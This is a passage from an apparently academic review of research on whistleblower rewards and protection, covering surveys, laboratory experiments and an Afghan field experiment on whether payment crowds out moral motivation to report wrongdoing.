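Even if a reward leaves moral motivation intact, it could lead employees to skip their company's internal channels, as the FCA and PRA feared. Only external reports earn a reward, and an internal report may resolve the matter before a regulator imposes any penalty for the employee to share. Skipping internal channels would be a loss even if total reports rose, because a compliance department can sometimes stop the harm early, while a regulator usually acts after it has happened.

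Iwasaki (2018) used a model in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* to show that the opposite is also possible. In the model, an employee sees a crime coming and decides whether to tell the compliance department. The company then decides whether to go ahead with the crime. If it does, the employee can report it to the regulator and claim a reward.

In this example with invented numbers, the employee loses 5 if she reports internally and 20 if she reports externally. She also loses 30, in guilt or distress, if the crime goes ahead. The company will back down only if the compliance department steps in and the company also has reason to fear the regulator.

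If the reward is below 20, it doesn't cover the cost of an external report. The company knows that she won't go to the regulator, so it ignores the compliance department, and she has no reason to report internally either. Once the reward passes 20, she has a reason to report externally, so the company takes the threat seriously and an internal report stops the crime. If the reward is 40 and she waits, she gains 20 from the external report but loses 30 from the crime, which leaves her 10 worse off. Reporting internally costs her only 5, so she does better that way. Above 45, she does better by saying nothing internally, letting the crime happen and then reporting it externally to collect the reward.

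The point at which she changes her mind depends on how much the harm bothers her:

| Loss she feels if the crime goes ahead | Rewards at which she reports internally |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 30 | Between 20 and 45 |
| 60 | Between 20 and 75 |

A moderate external reward can therefore increase internal reporting, and tempting a conscientious employee away from it takes a larger reward. Iwasaki's later survey tested the second prediction. Participants said what reward would stop them from going to the compliance department first, assuming that they would lose the reward if the department fixed the problem. Of the 315 participants, 177 instead chose the option of always reporting internally first.

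As the model predicts, this answer was more common among prosocial participants (61.1 percent) than among individualistic ones (45.5 percent). But individualistic participants were less likely to report internally to begin with, which may explain some of the gap. Among people who would have reported internally without a reward, 67 to 70 percent of the prosocial group and 54 to 63 percent of the individualistic group would always have done so first. These are ranges because six of the 177 had earlier given a contradictory answer. The difference could therefore be from about 5 to 16 percentage points, and at the lower end it could easily be due to chance.

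Iwasaki concludes that rewards reduce internal reporting less than people generally believe, and that this effect should not stop governments from introducing them. However, the effect may be more concerning than this conclusion suggests. A reward of $200,000 might discourage 29.2 percent of those who would otherwise have reported internally, and the average SEC award up to 2022 was much larger, at about $4.8 million. Participants on lower incomes also gave up internal reporting for smaller rewards.

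However, the survey assumed a harsher choice than many employees face. If an employee reports internally and then to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the second report as if it had arrived on the date of the first. If the company investigates and passes on its findings, the employee gets credit for those too. Employees mainly risk losing the reward when the company stops the wrongdoing before it becomes large, which is also when an internal report does the most good.

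Most people who seek rewards report internally first. Iwasaki (2018) cites interviews by Kesselheim and colleagues with people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act. Of the 22 who were employees of those companies, 18 had first reported internally. In a count by the National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, 96 of 107 employees had done the same. The SEC puts the figure at about 83 percent for the insiders it had rewarded, although this includes some who believed that their superiors already knew.

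We can't tell from these figures what the rewards changed, because the figures leave out everyone whose internal report solved the problem and lack a comparison group of similar employees who couldn't earn a reward. They do rule out the idea that rewards make nearly everyone bypass their employer.

Employees have other reasons for avoiding internal channels. In the Ethics Resource Center's survey, 59 percent of those who had not reported internally did not expect the company to do anything, 46 percent feared retaliation, and 39 percent doubted they would remain anonymous. Protection can help with the last two concerns, but the first will remain unless the company acts on reports. In an earlier experiment, Feldman and Lobel found that when misconduct harmed the public but benefited the organisation or its senior managers, employees saw reporting to a state agency as the most effective and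 justifiable step. Some employees would therefore bypass the company even without a reward.

### What people say and what they do

Saying in a survey that you would report wrongdoing is much easier than reporting it. In Iwasaki's experiment, 75.2 percent of participants said they would probably report to the regulator. In the federal survey that Dungan and colleagues analysed, only about 12 percent of those who had seen illegal or wasteful activity had reported it outside their agency. The cases differ, and a car maker's illegal pollution is probably more alarming than much of the waste in a government office, but this probably does not fully explain such a large gap.

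Researchers mainly want to compare people's answers under different laws, so exaggeration is a serious problem only if some people exaggerate more than others. Those who most want to think of themselves as good may well overstate their courage the most, and it is easy to claim that one would always report internally first, whatever the reward. Feldman and Lobel's finding that people underestimate how much money influences their own answers supports this concern.

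Surveys that use vignettes may also make protection look less important than it is. Iwasaki cites work by Sebastian Oelrich (2021), who compared the causes of intended and actual whistleblowing. Oelrich found that the same factors mattered for both, and that age and gender had similar effects, but that the threat of retaliation and companies' compliance measures had larger effects on what people did than on what they said they would do. Even in studies of intentions, the threat of retaliation matters a good deal. A 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran found a correlation of −0.27 between that threat and the intention to report, compared with 0.19 for age.

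In the federal survey, by contrast, fear of reprisal predicted stated willingness to report but not actual reporting. One possible reason, which the survey can't confirm or rule out, is that employees described their fears after they had already reported or kept quiet. Those who reported and suffered for it would have learned to be afraid, which could hide the effect of fear on those who kept quiet.

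The vignette studies provide even less evidence on whether protection works better on people with strong moral motivation, as theory suggests it might. All of Iwasaki's participants faced the same risk of retaliation, so the experiment could not test this. Feldman and Lobel varied protection and expected it to work better than money where people's motives were moral. Their finding that women cared more about both ethics and protection fits that expectation, but it is indirect evidence at best.

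Sample size is the other weakness. Suppose a researcher offers a reward to half of N participants, and about half of all participants say they would report. The standard error of the reward's average effect, which is a measure of how far chance is likely to throw off the estimate, is

1 / √N

Now suppose that half the participants have strong moral motivation and half have weak, and the researcher wants the interaction effect. Each of the four cells now contains only a quarter of the participants, and the errors of all four add up. The standard error doubles to

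2 / √N

A researcher needs four times as many participants to detect an interaction effect as to detect an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the interaction effect is half as large.

Feldman and Lobel had more than 2,000 participants and eight versions of the law, or roughly 250 people per version if they divided them evenly, so comparing two versions involves about 500 people. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected, a true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. With 500 people, that means an average effect of about 12.5 percentage points or an interaction effect of about 25 points. Detecting an interaction effect of 10 points would require about 3,100 people for the same two versions. Finer answer scales and statistical adjustments reduce these numbers somewhat, but the interaction effect remains much harder to detect than the average effect.

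The lack of an interaction effect in a small study is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, and this applies to Iwasaki's finding that the two groups named similar amounts. When a small study does find an interaction, it has probably overestimated the size, because a modest effect reaches statistical significance in a small sample only when chance has exaggerated it.

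## Laboratory experiments with real money

In a laboratory experiment, reporting can cost a participant a few dollars and take money from someone else in the room, whereas a survey participant gives up nothing by saying she would report her boss. These sums are tiny compared with the career a whistleblower may risk, but they make it a little harder for participants to overstate their courage.

Researchers in a laboratory can also observe wrongdoing that nobody reports. When they give participants a chance to cheat, they know who cheated, who saw it and who reported it. They can then change one rule, such as the reward, and keep everything else the same. However, the experiments are less realistic than a workplace, because the participants are mostly students, the "company" lasts about an hour, and nobody's livelihood depends on the result.

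### A company that can cheat the public

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, recruited 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each session, six students played members of the public. The others formed companies of three, each with a manager and two employees. Each company's members first did some tasks together, such as telling Klee's paintings from Kandinsky's, and all three earned money whenever at least one of them was right. Butler and colleagues hoped this would create some loyalty. In a later game, company members cooperated slightly better with each other than members of the public did.

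The main part of the experiment had three steps (with amounts converted to dollars):

1. Each employee solved up to 12 addition problems. A correct answer earned her $1 and added 50 cents to a company fund, half of which went to the manager and a quarter to each employee.
2. The manager could double the fund honestly, by solving at least eight of 12 harder problems, or he could "break the law". Breaking the law took $1 from each of the six members of the public. If the fund was full, it also gave each employee an extra $3.
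3. Without knowing what the manager had chosen, each employee said whether she would report him if he had broken the law. Reporting cost her $2.50 and cost him $7. The public got nothing back, and she kept her share of the illegal gain.

In about half of the sessions, a whistleblower also received $5, which turned her loss of $2.50 into a gain of $2.50.

In some sessions, Butler and colleagues also let members of the public send the whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face. They varied what the public knew, too. In some sessions, members of the public knew that the manager's law-breaking cost them money, while in others they knew only that he could break the law. This was meant to imitate the difference between, for example, fraud against a public health insurer, where people can see who suffers, and insider trading, where they mostly can't. Employees always knew how much the public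 knew.

This gave eight versions of the experiment, and each employee took part in only one. The table shows how many said they would report.

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, no messages | 19% (5 of 26) | 59% (20 of 34) |
| Public unaware of the harm, messages | 9% (2 of 22) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Public aware of the harm, no messages | 23% (5 of 22) | 21% (5 of 24) |
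| Public aware of the harm, messages | 18% (5 of 28) | 57% (17 of 30) |

Across all versions, 17 percent of employees would report without a reward and 46 percent would with one. Rewards may also have affected managers' behavior. Five of 49 managers broke the law when there was no reward for reporting and three of 54 when there was one, but these numbers are far too small to show that rewards deterred anyone.

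The stakes were real but smaller than they appear. An employee's choice affected her earnings only if the computer picked this stage for payment (one chance in four), the computer picked her instead of her colleague (one in two), and the manager had broken the law, which only about 8 percent did. An employee who chose to report therefore had about a 1 percent chance of losing her $2.50, an average cost of 2.5 cents. She couldn't have known how honest the managers would be, but she could have worked out that promising to report would cost her fairly little on average.

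This matters less for comparisons between versions, because the same discount applied to the reward. Butler and colleagues also cite a review by Brandts and Charness of dozens of experiments in which people either committed to a choice in advance or decided on the spot. The review found no effect that appeared when people committed in advance but was absent when they decided on the spot.

### Whether payment spoils the wish for approval

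Butler and colleagues found that when the public knew about the harm, allowing messages from the public raised paid reporting from 21 to 57 percent. Unpaid reporting fell from 23 to 18 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. They had expected messages to encourage unpaid reporting more, because whistleblowers could hope for some gratitude from a public that knew about the harm, but a reward could make them look greedy. They concluded that rewards had not crowded out the wish for approval.

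There was also no sign in the messages that people thought less of paid whistleblowers. Overall, 63 percent of the public sent a smiling face and only 4 percent a frowning one. Nobody sent a frowning face to a whistleblower who could collect a reward. Where the public knew about the harm, 39 percent sent a smiling face when there was no reward and 63 percent when there was one, though this difference too could be due to chance. Butler and colleagues suggest that the public may have taken the reward to mean that reporting was the right thing to do.

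They also asked participants about four real cases. Participants found whistleblowing least acceptable in the case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and most acceptable in the case of Tenet, a hospital company. The Tenet whistleblower had received a reward and the Enron whistleblower had not, but the cases differ in so many other ways that the comparison gives only a hint about the effect of rewards.

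Employees seem to have expected more disapproval than they got. In the versions where the public didn't know about the harm, the prospect of messages from the public lowered reporting by about 16 percentage points on average, with or without a reward. Yet more than 70 percent of the public in those versions sent a smiling face. If real employees make the same mistake, some of them stay silent because they wrongly expect the public to disapprove.

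Where the public knew about the harm, the reward raised reporting by 39 points with messages and lowered it by 2 points without them, a difference of about 41 points. The direction of this difference is fairly certain, but its size is not, because each version had only 20 to 34 employees. The standard error is about 17 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 74 points.

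Where the public didn't know about the harm, the evidence is much weaker. The reward added 40 points without messages and 31 points with them, so its effect was slightly smaller when others could judge, as the crowding-out theory predicts. But the standard error of this 9-point difference is again 17 points, so the result is compatible with a large amount of crowding out and with none.

Butler and colleagues also tested only one reward, worth twice what reporting cost. They did not test a reward of about $2.50, which would have roughly canceled out the whistleblower's loss. Rewards of that relative size are the risky ones in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

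The audience was also unusually gentle. Six strangers could send a face to someone they knew only as a participant in a game. The manager and the other employee could not send one, although a real whistleblower usually worries most about the people she has to keep working with.

### Why private conscience is harder to test

Some people report because they couldn't live with staying silent, whether or not others are watching. To find out whether money weakens that motive, researchers have to identify these people in advance or observe the same person deciding both with and without a reward. Butler and colleagues did neither and did not measure moral motivation, so their experiment tests image motivation, specifically how much people care about being judged by others.

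The rise from 19 to 59 percent in the first row of the table does not show whether the reward put anyone off reporting. Perhaps all of the 19 percent who would report for nothing would also report for money, and another 40 percent joined them. Or perhaps the reward put off all of the 19 percent, and 59 percent who would otherwise have kept quiet took their place. Both would produce the same reporting rates. The second seems far-fetched, but it is quite plausible that the reward puts off a quarter of the unpaid whistleblowers and attracts many more people.

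The versions without messages come closest to testing private conscience, and their results differ. The reward tripled reporting when the public didn't know about the harm, but made no difference when the public knew (23 percent reported without it and 21 percent with it). Butler and colleagues call this "a different type of crowding out." Visible harm may give employees a stronger moral reason to report, which the money displaces. Or employees may feel that they are choosing between the company and the public, and turn down the money to prove to themselves that they are loyal to the company.

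If visible harm strengthened people's moral reasons, as the first explanation holds, more of them should have reported without a reward, but only slightly more did (23 percent against 19). As for the second explanation, nobody measured how loyal employees felt when they turned the reward down. The gap between 59 and 21 percent is too big to dismiss as chance, but Butler and colleagues did not design the experiment to study it, and comparing eight small groups in many ways is likely to produce a surprising result somewhere.

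Loyalty did matter in another way. Employees who owed more of their first-stage earnings to their teammates' answers were less likely to report the manager. Of the employee characteristics that Butler and colleagues tested, including gender and whether they studied economics, this was the only one that predicted reporting. Some shared arithmetic and a quiz about paintings were enough to produce this effect, so it may be stronger among real colleagues who have worked together for years.

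### Left-leaning and right-leaning participants

Only some of the participants may have responded to public judgement. An earlier draft with the same title, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), covered 324 of the students. The researchers asked them to place themselves on a political scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and counted answers from 0 to 4 as left-leaning.

Money made both left-leaning and right-leaning employees more willing to report. When others could send messages judging them, left-leaning employees reported less if the public didn't know about the harm and more if it did. Right-leaning employees reported at much the same rate whether or not they could be judged.

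The researchers had not expected this, so they repeated part of the experiment with 153 students at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, where only 29 percent of the employees leaned left. All of these employees could earn a reward. As predicted, messages made no difference overall in Dallas, but the left-leaning minority again reacted to them.

Repeating the experiment was right, but the groups were very small. Dallas had 70 employees, so about 20 leaned left, or roughly five in each of the four versions. Some estimates from California are also hard to believe. One implies that messages cut reporting among left-leaning employees by 93 percentage points, more than the reporting rate in any version of the experiment. Estimates like this usually come from a statistical model fitted to too few people. The 2020 version of the paper leaves out the political result.

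Political orientation is not a measure of conscience either. In California, left-leaning and right-leaning employees were about equally likely to report overall. If the result is real, people can differ in how much they care about being judged yet be equally willing to report. A study that treats "moral people" as one group might then mix people whom publicity encourages with people who are indifferent to it.

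### Small rewards, fines and simple instructions

The reward in Butler and colleagues' experiment was generous compared with the cost of reporting. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) compared rewards of different sizes with fines for staying silent and with a bare instruction to report. In the experiment, a player could increase his own profit at the expense of others. The others found out and could report him to an authority, which could then punish him. All three approaches led more people to report, and fines worked best.

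A $5 fine for silence and a $5 reward for reporting should have the same effect on someone who cares only about money, because either way she is $5 better off if she reports. But many people dislike losing $5 more than they enjoy gaining it, which could explain why fines worked better than rewards. Schmolke and Utikal had raised this possibility in advance.

They also point out that an authority can fine a silent witness only if it knows she was a witness, and it wants whistleblowers because it lacks the means to find out such things. A reward avoids this problem by getting witnesses to identify themselves. Experimenters always know who saw what, so laboratory experiments probably make fines look more effective than they would be in practice.

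Even modest rewards led to more reporting than no incentive. This is consistent with Feldman and Lobel's survey, in which low rewards did badly only compared with other incentives.

The bare instruction had an effect even though it involved no money. Schmolke and Utikal mention the idea that a law can change people's preferences, or remind them of what others expect, even if nobody enforces it. An authority that can get more reports by telling people to report avoids the risk that payment will make whistleblowers' motives look bad. A laboratory experiment can't show whether such an instruction would still work after employees had seen colleagues ignore it for years without consequences.

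Participants were also more likely to report misconduct if they had lost money through it than if they were unaffected or had profited. In a second experiment, victims reported more often when the misconduct had also harmed the authority than when the authority had gained from it or was unaffected. This matters for internal reporting because companies often profit from misconduct, at least for a while, and employees may reasonably doubt that their company will punish someone who is making it money.

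Victims who report may be seeking justice, revenge or both, and the reporting rates don't distinguish these motives. Schmolke and Utikal recorded some character traits, but their main findings are about incentives and situations and don't show whether rewards work differently on people with strong and weak moral motivation. They also described the game in neutral terms, without the language of companies and law-breaking that Butler and colleagues used, so participants may have had little moral motivation for a payment to crowd out.

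Butler and colleagues also mention Breuer's 2013 experiment on tax evasion, in which participants could report another person's tax declaration. Rewards again had a strong positive effect, with little evidence of crowding out.

### Who reports at their own expense

In *Business Ethics in Organizations* (2016), Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr studied what kind of person reports wrongdoing when reporting costs money. As in Butler and colleagues' experiment, the employee profited from the manager's wrongdoing, someone outside the company lost, and reporting was expensive. According to Butler and colleagues, employees who were more altruistic and more concerned about ethical issues were more likely to report.

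Iwasaki's survey results were in the same direction, but the laboratory result is more convincing because participants could lose money by reporting. The laboratory result suggests that measures of moral motivation capture something that affects behaviour, not just how much people like to describe themselves as good.

However, Bartuli and colleagues studied personality without testing policies, and Butler and colleagues tested a policy without measuring moral motivation. To find out whether money works differently on conscientious people, an experiment would have to test a policy and measure moral motivation in a large sample. If Butler and colleagues had split their 206 employees into equal groups with strong and weak moral motivation, they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference in the policy's effect between the groups only if it was about 39 percentage points or more. They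 would probably have missed a difference of 10 points, which would matter a great deal to a regulator.

### Whistleblowers who took part in the crime

The people in these experiments were mostly bystanders, even if some of them profited. Schmolke and Utikal borrow a distinction from Breuer between "watchdog" whistleblowers, who had no part in the wrongdoing, and "traitorous" ones, who did. Much of the laboratory research is about the second kind, especially companies that fix prices and officials who take bribes. Someone who has just agreed to cheat customers presumably doesn't have a strong moral motive to report the agreement, so this research provides some evidence of how incentives work when moral motivation is weak.

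Such people respond to money, but not always as an authority would like. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) had participants act as competing firms and set prices once. When members could reduce their fines by reporting the cartel, fewer cartels formed and prices fell. When the whistleblower instead received the fines that the other members paid, many cartels formed and prices were high. Participants may have joined cartels to earn the reward for exposing them.

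When participants played repeatedly in an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues (2012), a reward for reporting led to very high reporting rates and lower prices. In a bribery experiment by Schikora (2011), reducing the whistleblower's punishment deterred some bribes but made the remaining corrupt deals more stable. One partner in a corrupt deal can use the threat of reporting to make the other keep to it.

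These experiments suggest that the two American programmes are right to cut or refuse awards to people who took part in the wrongdoing. A drawback of such rules is that these people often have the best evidence.

### Protection and false reports

Researchers have studied payments more than protection. In a review of the economic and legal research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) note that protection reduces the harm whistleblowers suffer but may also encourage meritless claims. For example, an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could accuse her employer of fraud because the law would then make it harder to dismiss her.

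*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which an employer could misbehave, an employee could report the employer truthfully or falsely, and a prosecutor decided whether to investigate. When protection was easy to obtain, employees made more true reports and more false ones. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on employers. These problems were smaller when protection required meeting a stricter, fact-based standard.

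This resembles Casey and Niblett's argument that an easy way to report attracts weak claims, except that here the attraction is job security instead of a reward. The experiment did not separate employees by moral motivation, but it suggests how the two groups might affect each other. An employee with a strong conscience would probably not invent a fraud to save her job, but if others do, the prosecutor can't tell her report from theirs. Protection could therefore make it safer for her to report but less likely that anyone acts on her report.

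A stricter standard may keep honest employees quiet if they would lose their protection by being wrong. An honest employee often has only part of the evidence, and she may not know whether it will be enough until she has reported.

### When a report has no consequences

Protection and rewards help little if nobody acts on reports. In *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, Krügel and Uhl (2023) cite a study by Soltes of almost 250 firms, in which one in five attempts to report misconduct internally met an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email. They also cite Ernst & Young surveys in which only 35 to 45 percent of employees worldwide believed their company had ever penalised people for breaking its standards of conduct.

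They tested the effect of such weak systems on 354 students in Jena and Munich. The students played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, a player could take a safe option worth €1 or a risky one that normally paid €1.50. Each risky choice had a 0.3 percent chance of wiping out the whole group's earnings, much as one employee's misconduct can ruin a company if outsiders discover it.

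In one version of the game, players could pay 10 cents to report someone who had taken the risky option, and that person had a 50 percent chance of losing the 50-cent bonus. Reporting was anonymous and nobody could retaliate. In two other versions nobody could report; the bonus was certain in one and paid half the time in the other. Krügel and Uhl later added a version with harsh punishment, with another 60 students in Jena.

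| Version | Share of choices that were risky |
|---|---|
| No reporting, bonus certain | 42% |
| No reporting, bonus paid half the time | 30% |
| Reporting, with weak and uncertain punishment | 56% |
| Reporting, with severe and certain punishment | 7% |

If players had cared only about money, the share of risky choices in the third version would have been between 30 and 42 percent, because the risky option there was worth at most a guaranteed bonus and at least a bonus paid half the time. The actual share was 56 percent. The difference from 42 percent narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. The reporting system clearly did not reduce risky choices, and players hardly used it. Of 651 risky choices, 71 led to a report.

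Krügel and Uhl think that the reporting system crowded out people's motivation to behave well. A small penalty may have led players to treat the risk as a matter of price rather than conscience, so that they felt entitled to take it if they were willing to pay. Here it is potential wrongdoers who lose moral motivation, not potential whistleblowers. A badly designed system could therefore do a separate kind of harm that a researcher who studied only reporting would miss.

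Players don't seem to have been encouraged by taking their colleagues' silence as consent, which is another possible explanation. Krügel and Uhl found that 81 percent of those who had been reported after a risky choice made another one in the next round, compared with 84 percent of those who had not. The versions differed mainly in how many players never took the risk, which was 18 percent with weak punishment and 30 percent when nobody could report and the bonus was certain. Krügel and Uhl acknowledge that this is not direct evidence of crowding out.

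It is also debatable how wrong the risky choice was. Players earned about €11.80 each on average, so a group that lost everything would lose about €35. A 0.3 percent chance of this is an expected loss of about 11 cents, much less than the 50-cent bonus. The risky choice therefore made the group richer on average, although it put the other players' money at risk without their consent. Krügel and Uhl deliberately avoided calling it misconduct, and some conscientious players may have seen nothing to report.

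Krügel and Uhl divided players by their first choice. Those who began with the risky option kept choosing it at a high rate, while those who began with the safe one took more risks as the rounds went on. Players generally took more risks if their colleagues did. The first choice does not measure moral motivation, since a player might start with the safe option out of concern for others or because she was nervous about her own money. Krügel and Uhl used the division to track how risky behaviour spread, not to compare who reported.

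Players reported much more often when punishment was severe. In the added version, a reported player always earned only 25 cents for the round. Players took the risky option in 44 of 600 choices, and 19 of those 44 led to a report. Players used 27 percent of their opportunities to report, up from 5.5 percent, although reporting cost the same as before and nobody received a reward.

These players evidently cared what happened after a report, which suggests they wanted more than just to have told someone. Their reasons may have been selfish, because a punishment that scared a colleague out of taking risks also protected their own earnings. A few players told the experimenters afterwards that they hadn't reported anyone because it would not have reduced the chance of losing everything. They had overlooked the effect a report might have on later rounds.

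## Field experiments on paid reporting and other civic acts

The students in these laboratory experiments reported people they hardly knew, and the stakes were a few dollars or euros. Fiorin ran what he describes as the first field experiment on whistleblower rewards. Employees of 151 Afghan state schools decided whether to report colleagues for missing work.

Absence was common in these schools. When surveyors made unannounced visits to about 400 schools in May 2018, 28 percent of employees were missing. Some had good reasons, such as illness or a security threat. But teachers in a focus group in Kabul said that others were lazy or had second jobs, and that their connections with principals often kept them out of trouble. Pupils lost lessons, and the teachers who turned up had to watch the absent teachers' classes as well as their own. An employee who cared about the pupils therefore had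 a good reason to report absences, but she had to keep working with the person she reported, often in a small, close-knit community.

Fiorin chose schools where at least seven employees had been missing during the visit and telephoned only employees who had been present. The 2,040 participants were therefore probably more conscientious than their average colleague, at least about attendance.

Between July and September 2018, callers read each participant the names of ten colleagues, seven of whom had been missing during the visit. The participant said whether each colleague had been at work every day of the previous week. About half the participants had learned beforehand that they would receive 100 afghanis of phone credit (about $1.30, or two hours' pay) for each colleague they reported as absent, recently or in the past.

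The callers promised everyone confidentiality, but Fiorin varied what they said would happen to the reports. A third of the participants heard that only researchers would use their answers. The rest heard that the names might go to the Ministry of Education, which might punish the absentees. As an example of a punishment, the callers mentioned either a single pay cut of 20 afghanis or dismissal. Fiorin never sent the ministry any names, and the callers told everyone so at the end.

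The table shows how many participants reported at least one colleague absent in the previous week (the changes come from unrounded figures).

| | No reward | Reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment impossible | 6.4% of 345 | 12.1% of 339 | +5.7 points |
| Punishment possible | 15.2% of 677 | 10.5% of 679 | −4.8 points |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for either change. The difference between them is 10.5 points, with a standard error of 2.9.

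Most participants protected their colleagues in every condition. Participants said that about 80 percent of the people on their lists had been at work all week. When punishment was possible, offering a reward for reporting raised this share from 77.7 to 81.8 percent, partly because fewer participants gave vague answers such as "I don't know". The reward apparently led some people who would otherwise have been evasive to vouch for a colleague.

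### Why the same reward had opposite effects

Without a reward, participants reported more than twice as often when the ministry might act on their reports. Many of them evidently wanted something done about absence, and these were the people the reward discouraged from reporting. The German students in Krügel and Uhl's experiment also wanted their reports to have consequences.

The fall of 4.8 points means that the reward reduced the ministry's pool of potential whistleblowers by a net third or so. It may have deterred many more, because it presumably attracted some people too. If it attracted 5.7 percent of participants, as it did where reports were harmless, it must have deterred 10.5 percent, or about two-thirds of those who would have reported without a reward. It probably attracted fewer, since hurting a colleague is harder than answering a researcher's question.

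The $1.30 payment nearly doubled reporting where nobody could suffer as a result, so participants did not think it too small to bother with. They also did not refuse on principle to take money for information about colleagues.

The payment could still have been too small to persuade people to hurt a colleague. Fiorin accepts that people may particularly dislike being paid too little to harm someone, and that a larger reward might have raised reporting. This possibility was missing from the introduction to his 2021 draft, but he added it in the November 2022 version, after referees commented, and left the main figures unchanged. The article appeared in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2023.

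Fiorin also considers what participants might have inferred from the offer. If they had thought it meant the government was serious about absence, reporting should have risen, because they reported more when they expected action. If they had thought it meant hardly anyone else was reporting, the offer should have had the same effect whether or not punishment was possible.

### Whether the money made the reports less accurate

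The callers paid for every name without checking it, so participants could earn money by lying. Fiorin compared their reports with attendance recorded during up to three unannounced visits, payroll records, and what other participants said about the same colleague. He found no sign that the reward made reports less accurate.

Where punishment was possible, his estimates imply that unpaid participants reported about 3.0 percent of the colleagues who had missed every visit and 2.2 percent of those who had missed none. With the reward, the figures were 1.9 and 1.1 percent. Reporting fell by about 1.1 percentage points for both groups, so the reward did not just discourage false accusations.

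This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Fiorin estimates that he could reliably have detected only changes in accuracy of about 2 points or more. The gap between frequent absentees and reliable colleagues was smaller than that in all four groups, so the reward could have eliminated it without his detecting the change. The visits also took place months before or after the week that participants were describing.

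### Objecting to harm or losing a sense of duty

The opposite effects in the table fit three explanations of why the reward put people off, and do not show which is right. People may have objected to being paid for hurting a colleague, an objection that applies only if the colleague might suffer. The reward may instead have weakened their sense of civic duty. This fits equally well, because a report that the ministry never sees does no good, so people would feel no duty to make it. Bénabou and Tirole's account of reputation fits for the same reason, although the calls were confidential, so participants would mainly have been protecting their opinion of themselves.

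Fiorin prefers the first explanation because of an in-person survey of the employees a few months later. Of those who answered, 58.3 percent said that reporting absent colleagues was the right thing to do. Asked about reporting for a reward, 69.0 percent said it was wrong. Of these objectors, 37.3 percent called it immoral, and another 18.3 percent said they would report only if there were no reward.

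The surveyors always asked about unpaid reporting first, and Fiorin acknowledges that the contrast may have made paid reporting sound worse. About a quarter of employees would not answer the question about rewards. He suggests some of them may have seen paid reporting as an exchange that decent people shouldn't even consider.

The answers did match behaviour in one respect. Where punishment was possible, the reward reduced reporting only in schools where most of a participant's colleagues thought paid reporting was wrong. Reporting fell from 16.3 to 7.4 percent in those schools and barely changed in the others, from 15.2 to 15.9 percent.

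Fiorin classified participants by their colleagues' opinions, not their own, so this is a comparison of local norms rather than individual commitment. Participants in the two kinds of school were about equally willing to report without pay, so there is no sign that those in the disapproving schools had stronger moral motivation. The two groups seem to have differed in what they thought of being paid to report.

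In schools with a Tajik majority, where 90 percent of staff opposed paid reporting, the reward cut reporting by 10 percentage points. In Pashtun schools, where 61 percent opposed it, the reward cut reporting by about 4 points. If people object to being paid for harm, colleagues' disapproval should also matter more when punishment is possible. The estimates fit this prediction, but the difference is about 8 points with a standard error of 6, so it could be chance. Even so, Fiorin's advice to survey attitudes before introducing a reward seems sensible, since a survey costs little compared with a programme that drives whistleblowers away.

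The severity of the punishment made little difference to the reward's effect. The reward lowered reporting by 5.4 percentage points when the example was dismissal and by 4.1 points when it was a pay cut of 20 afghanis, a fifth of what the whistleblower would earn. Fiorin thinks people object to being paid for causing any harm, however slight. But they may also have given the examples little thought, since unpaid reporting was almost the same in both versions (15.3 and 15.1 percent).

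He does not rule out that the reward also weakened employees' sense of duty. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study an act that does good and harms nobody. If payment discourages such an act too, an objection to harming others cannot be the reason.

### Fear of retaliation

Participants were promised confidentiality, but before hearing the first name, 75.3 percent said they expected trouble if they reported someone. Fiorin found no evidence that employees of small schools worried more than employees of large ones. They should have if the reason was that a colleague can guess who reported him when only a few people saw that he was away.

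Participants who expected trouble reported less often, by about 8 percentage points on average. Among unpaid participants whose reports might lead to punishment, 12.9 percent of those who expected trouble reported someone, compared with 22.0 percent of those who did not expect it. This does not prove that removing the fear would close the gap, because frightened employees may also have been more loyal to their colleagues or less concerned about absence.

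Governments often justify rewards as compensation for the risk of reporting. In this experiment, where punishment was possible, the reward reduced reporting by 4.5 points among people who expected trouble and by 4.9 points among those who did not. The reward also did not make reporting seem more dangerous, since 75.8 percent expected trouble with it and 74.4 percent without it. This counts against the idea, drawn from Bénabou and Tirole's earlier work, that people treat a reward as a warning, though the promised $1.30 was too small to alarm many people.

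Afghanistan had no law protecting whistleblowers, and Fiorin gave every participant the same promise of confidentiality. His experiment therefore can't show how much protection would have helped, or whether it would have helped conscientious employees most.

### How far the Afghan result applies to other whistleblowers

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo's students reported more when they could earn a reward, even though reporting cost the manager money. Fiorin lists several possible reasons why his results differed. His participants were teachers and other school staff rather than Western students. They reported a named colleague for something that had already happened, while the students said in advance whether they would report a stranger. The ministry's penalties could also affect a colleague's life outside work, whereas the manager in the student experiment only received a smaller payment at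 the end.

The American reward programmes, which pay only for successful cases, differ even more from Fiorin's experiment. Employees who would refuse $1.30 for exposing a fellow teacher might feel differently about a large award for exposing a fraudulent employer. Fiorin doubts that paying for reports without checking them mattered much, because nobody mentioned it when explaining their views on rewards. He thinks his results apply more readily to nurses than to bankers, because nurses are more likely to share teachers' motives.

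### Paying people to give blood

In 1970 the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors would reduce the supply of blood, but economists were sceptical. Mellström and Johannesson tested his claim in an experiment with 262 students in Gothenburg, Sweden, who were not already donors, and published the results in 2008 as *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*.

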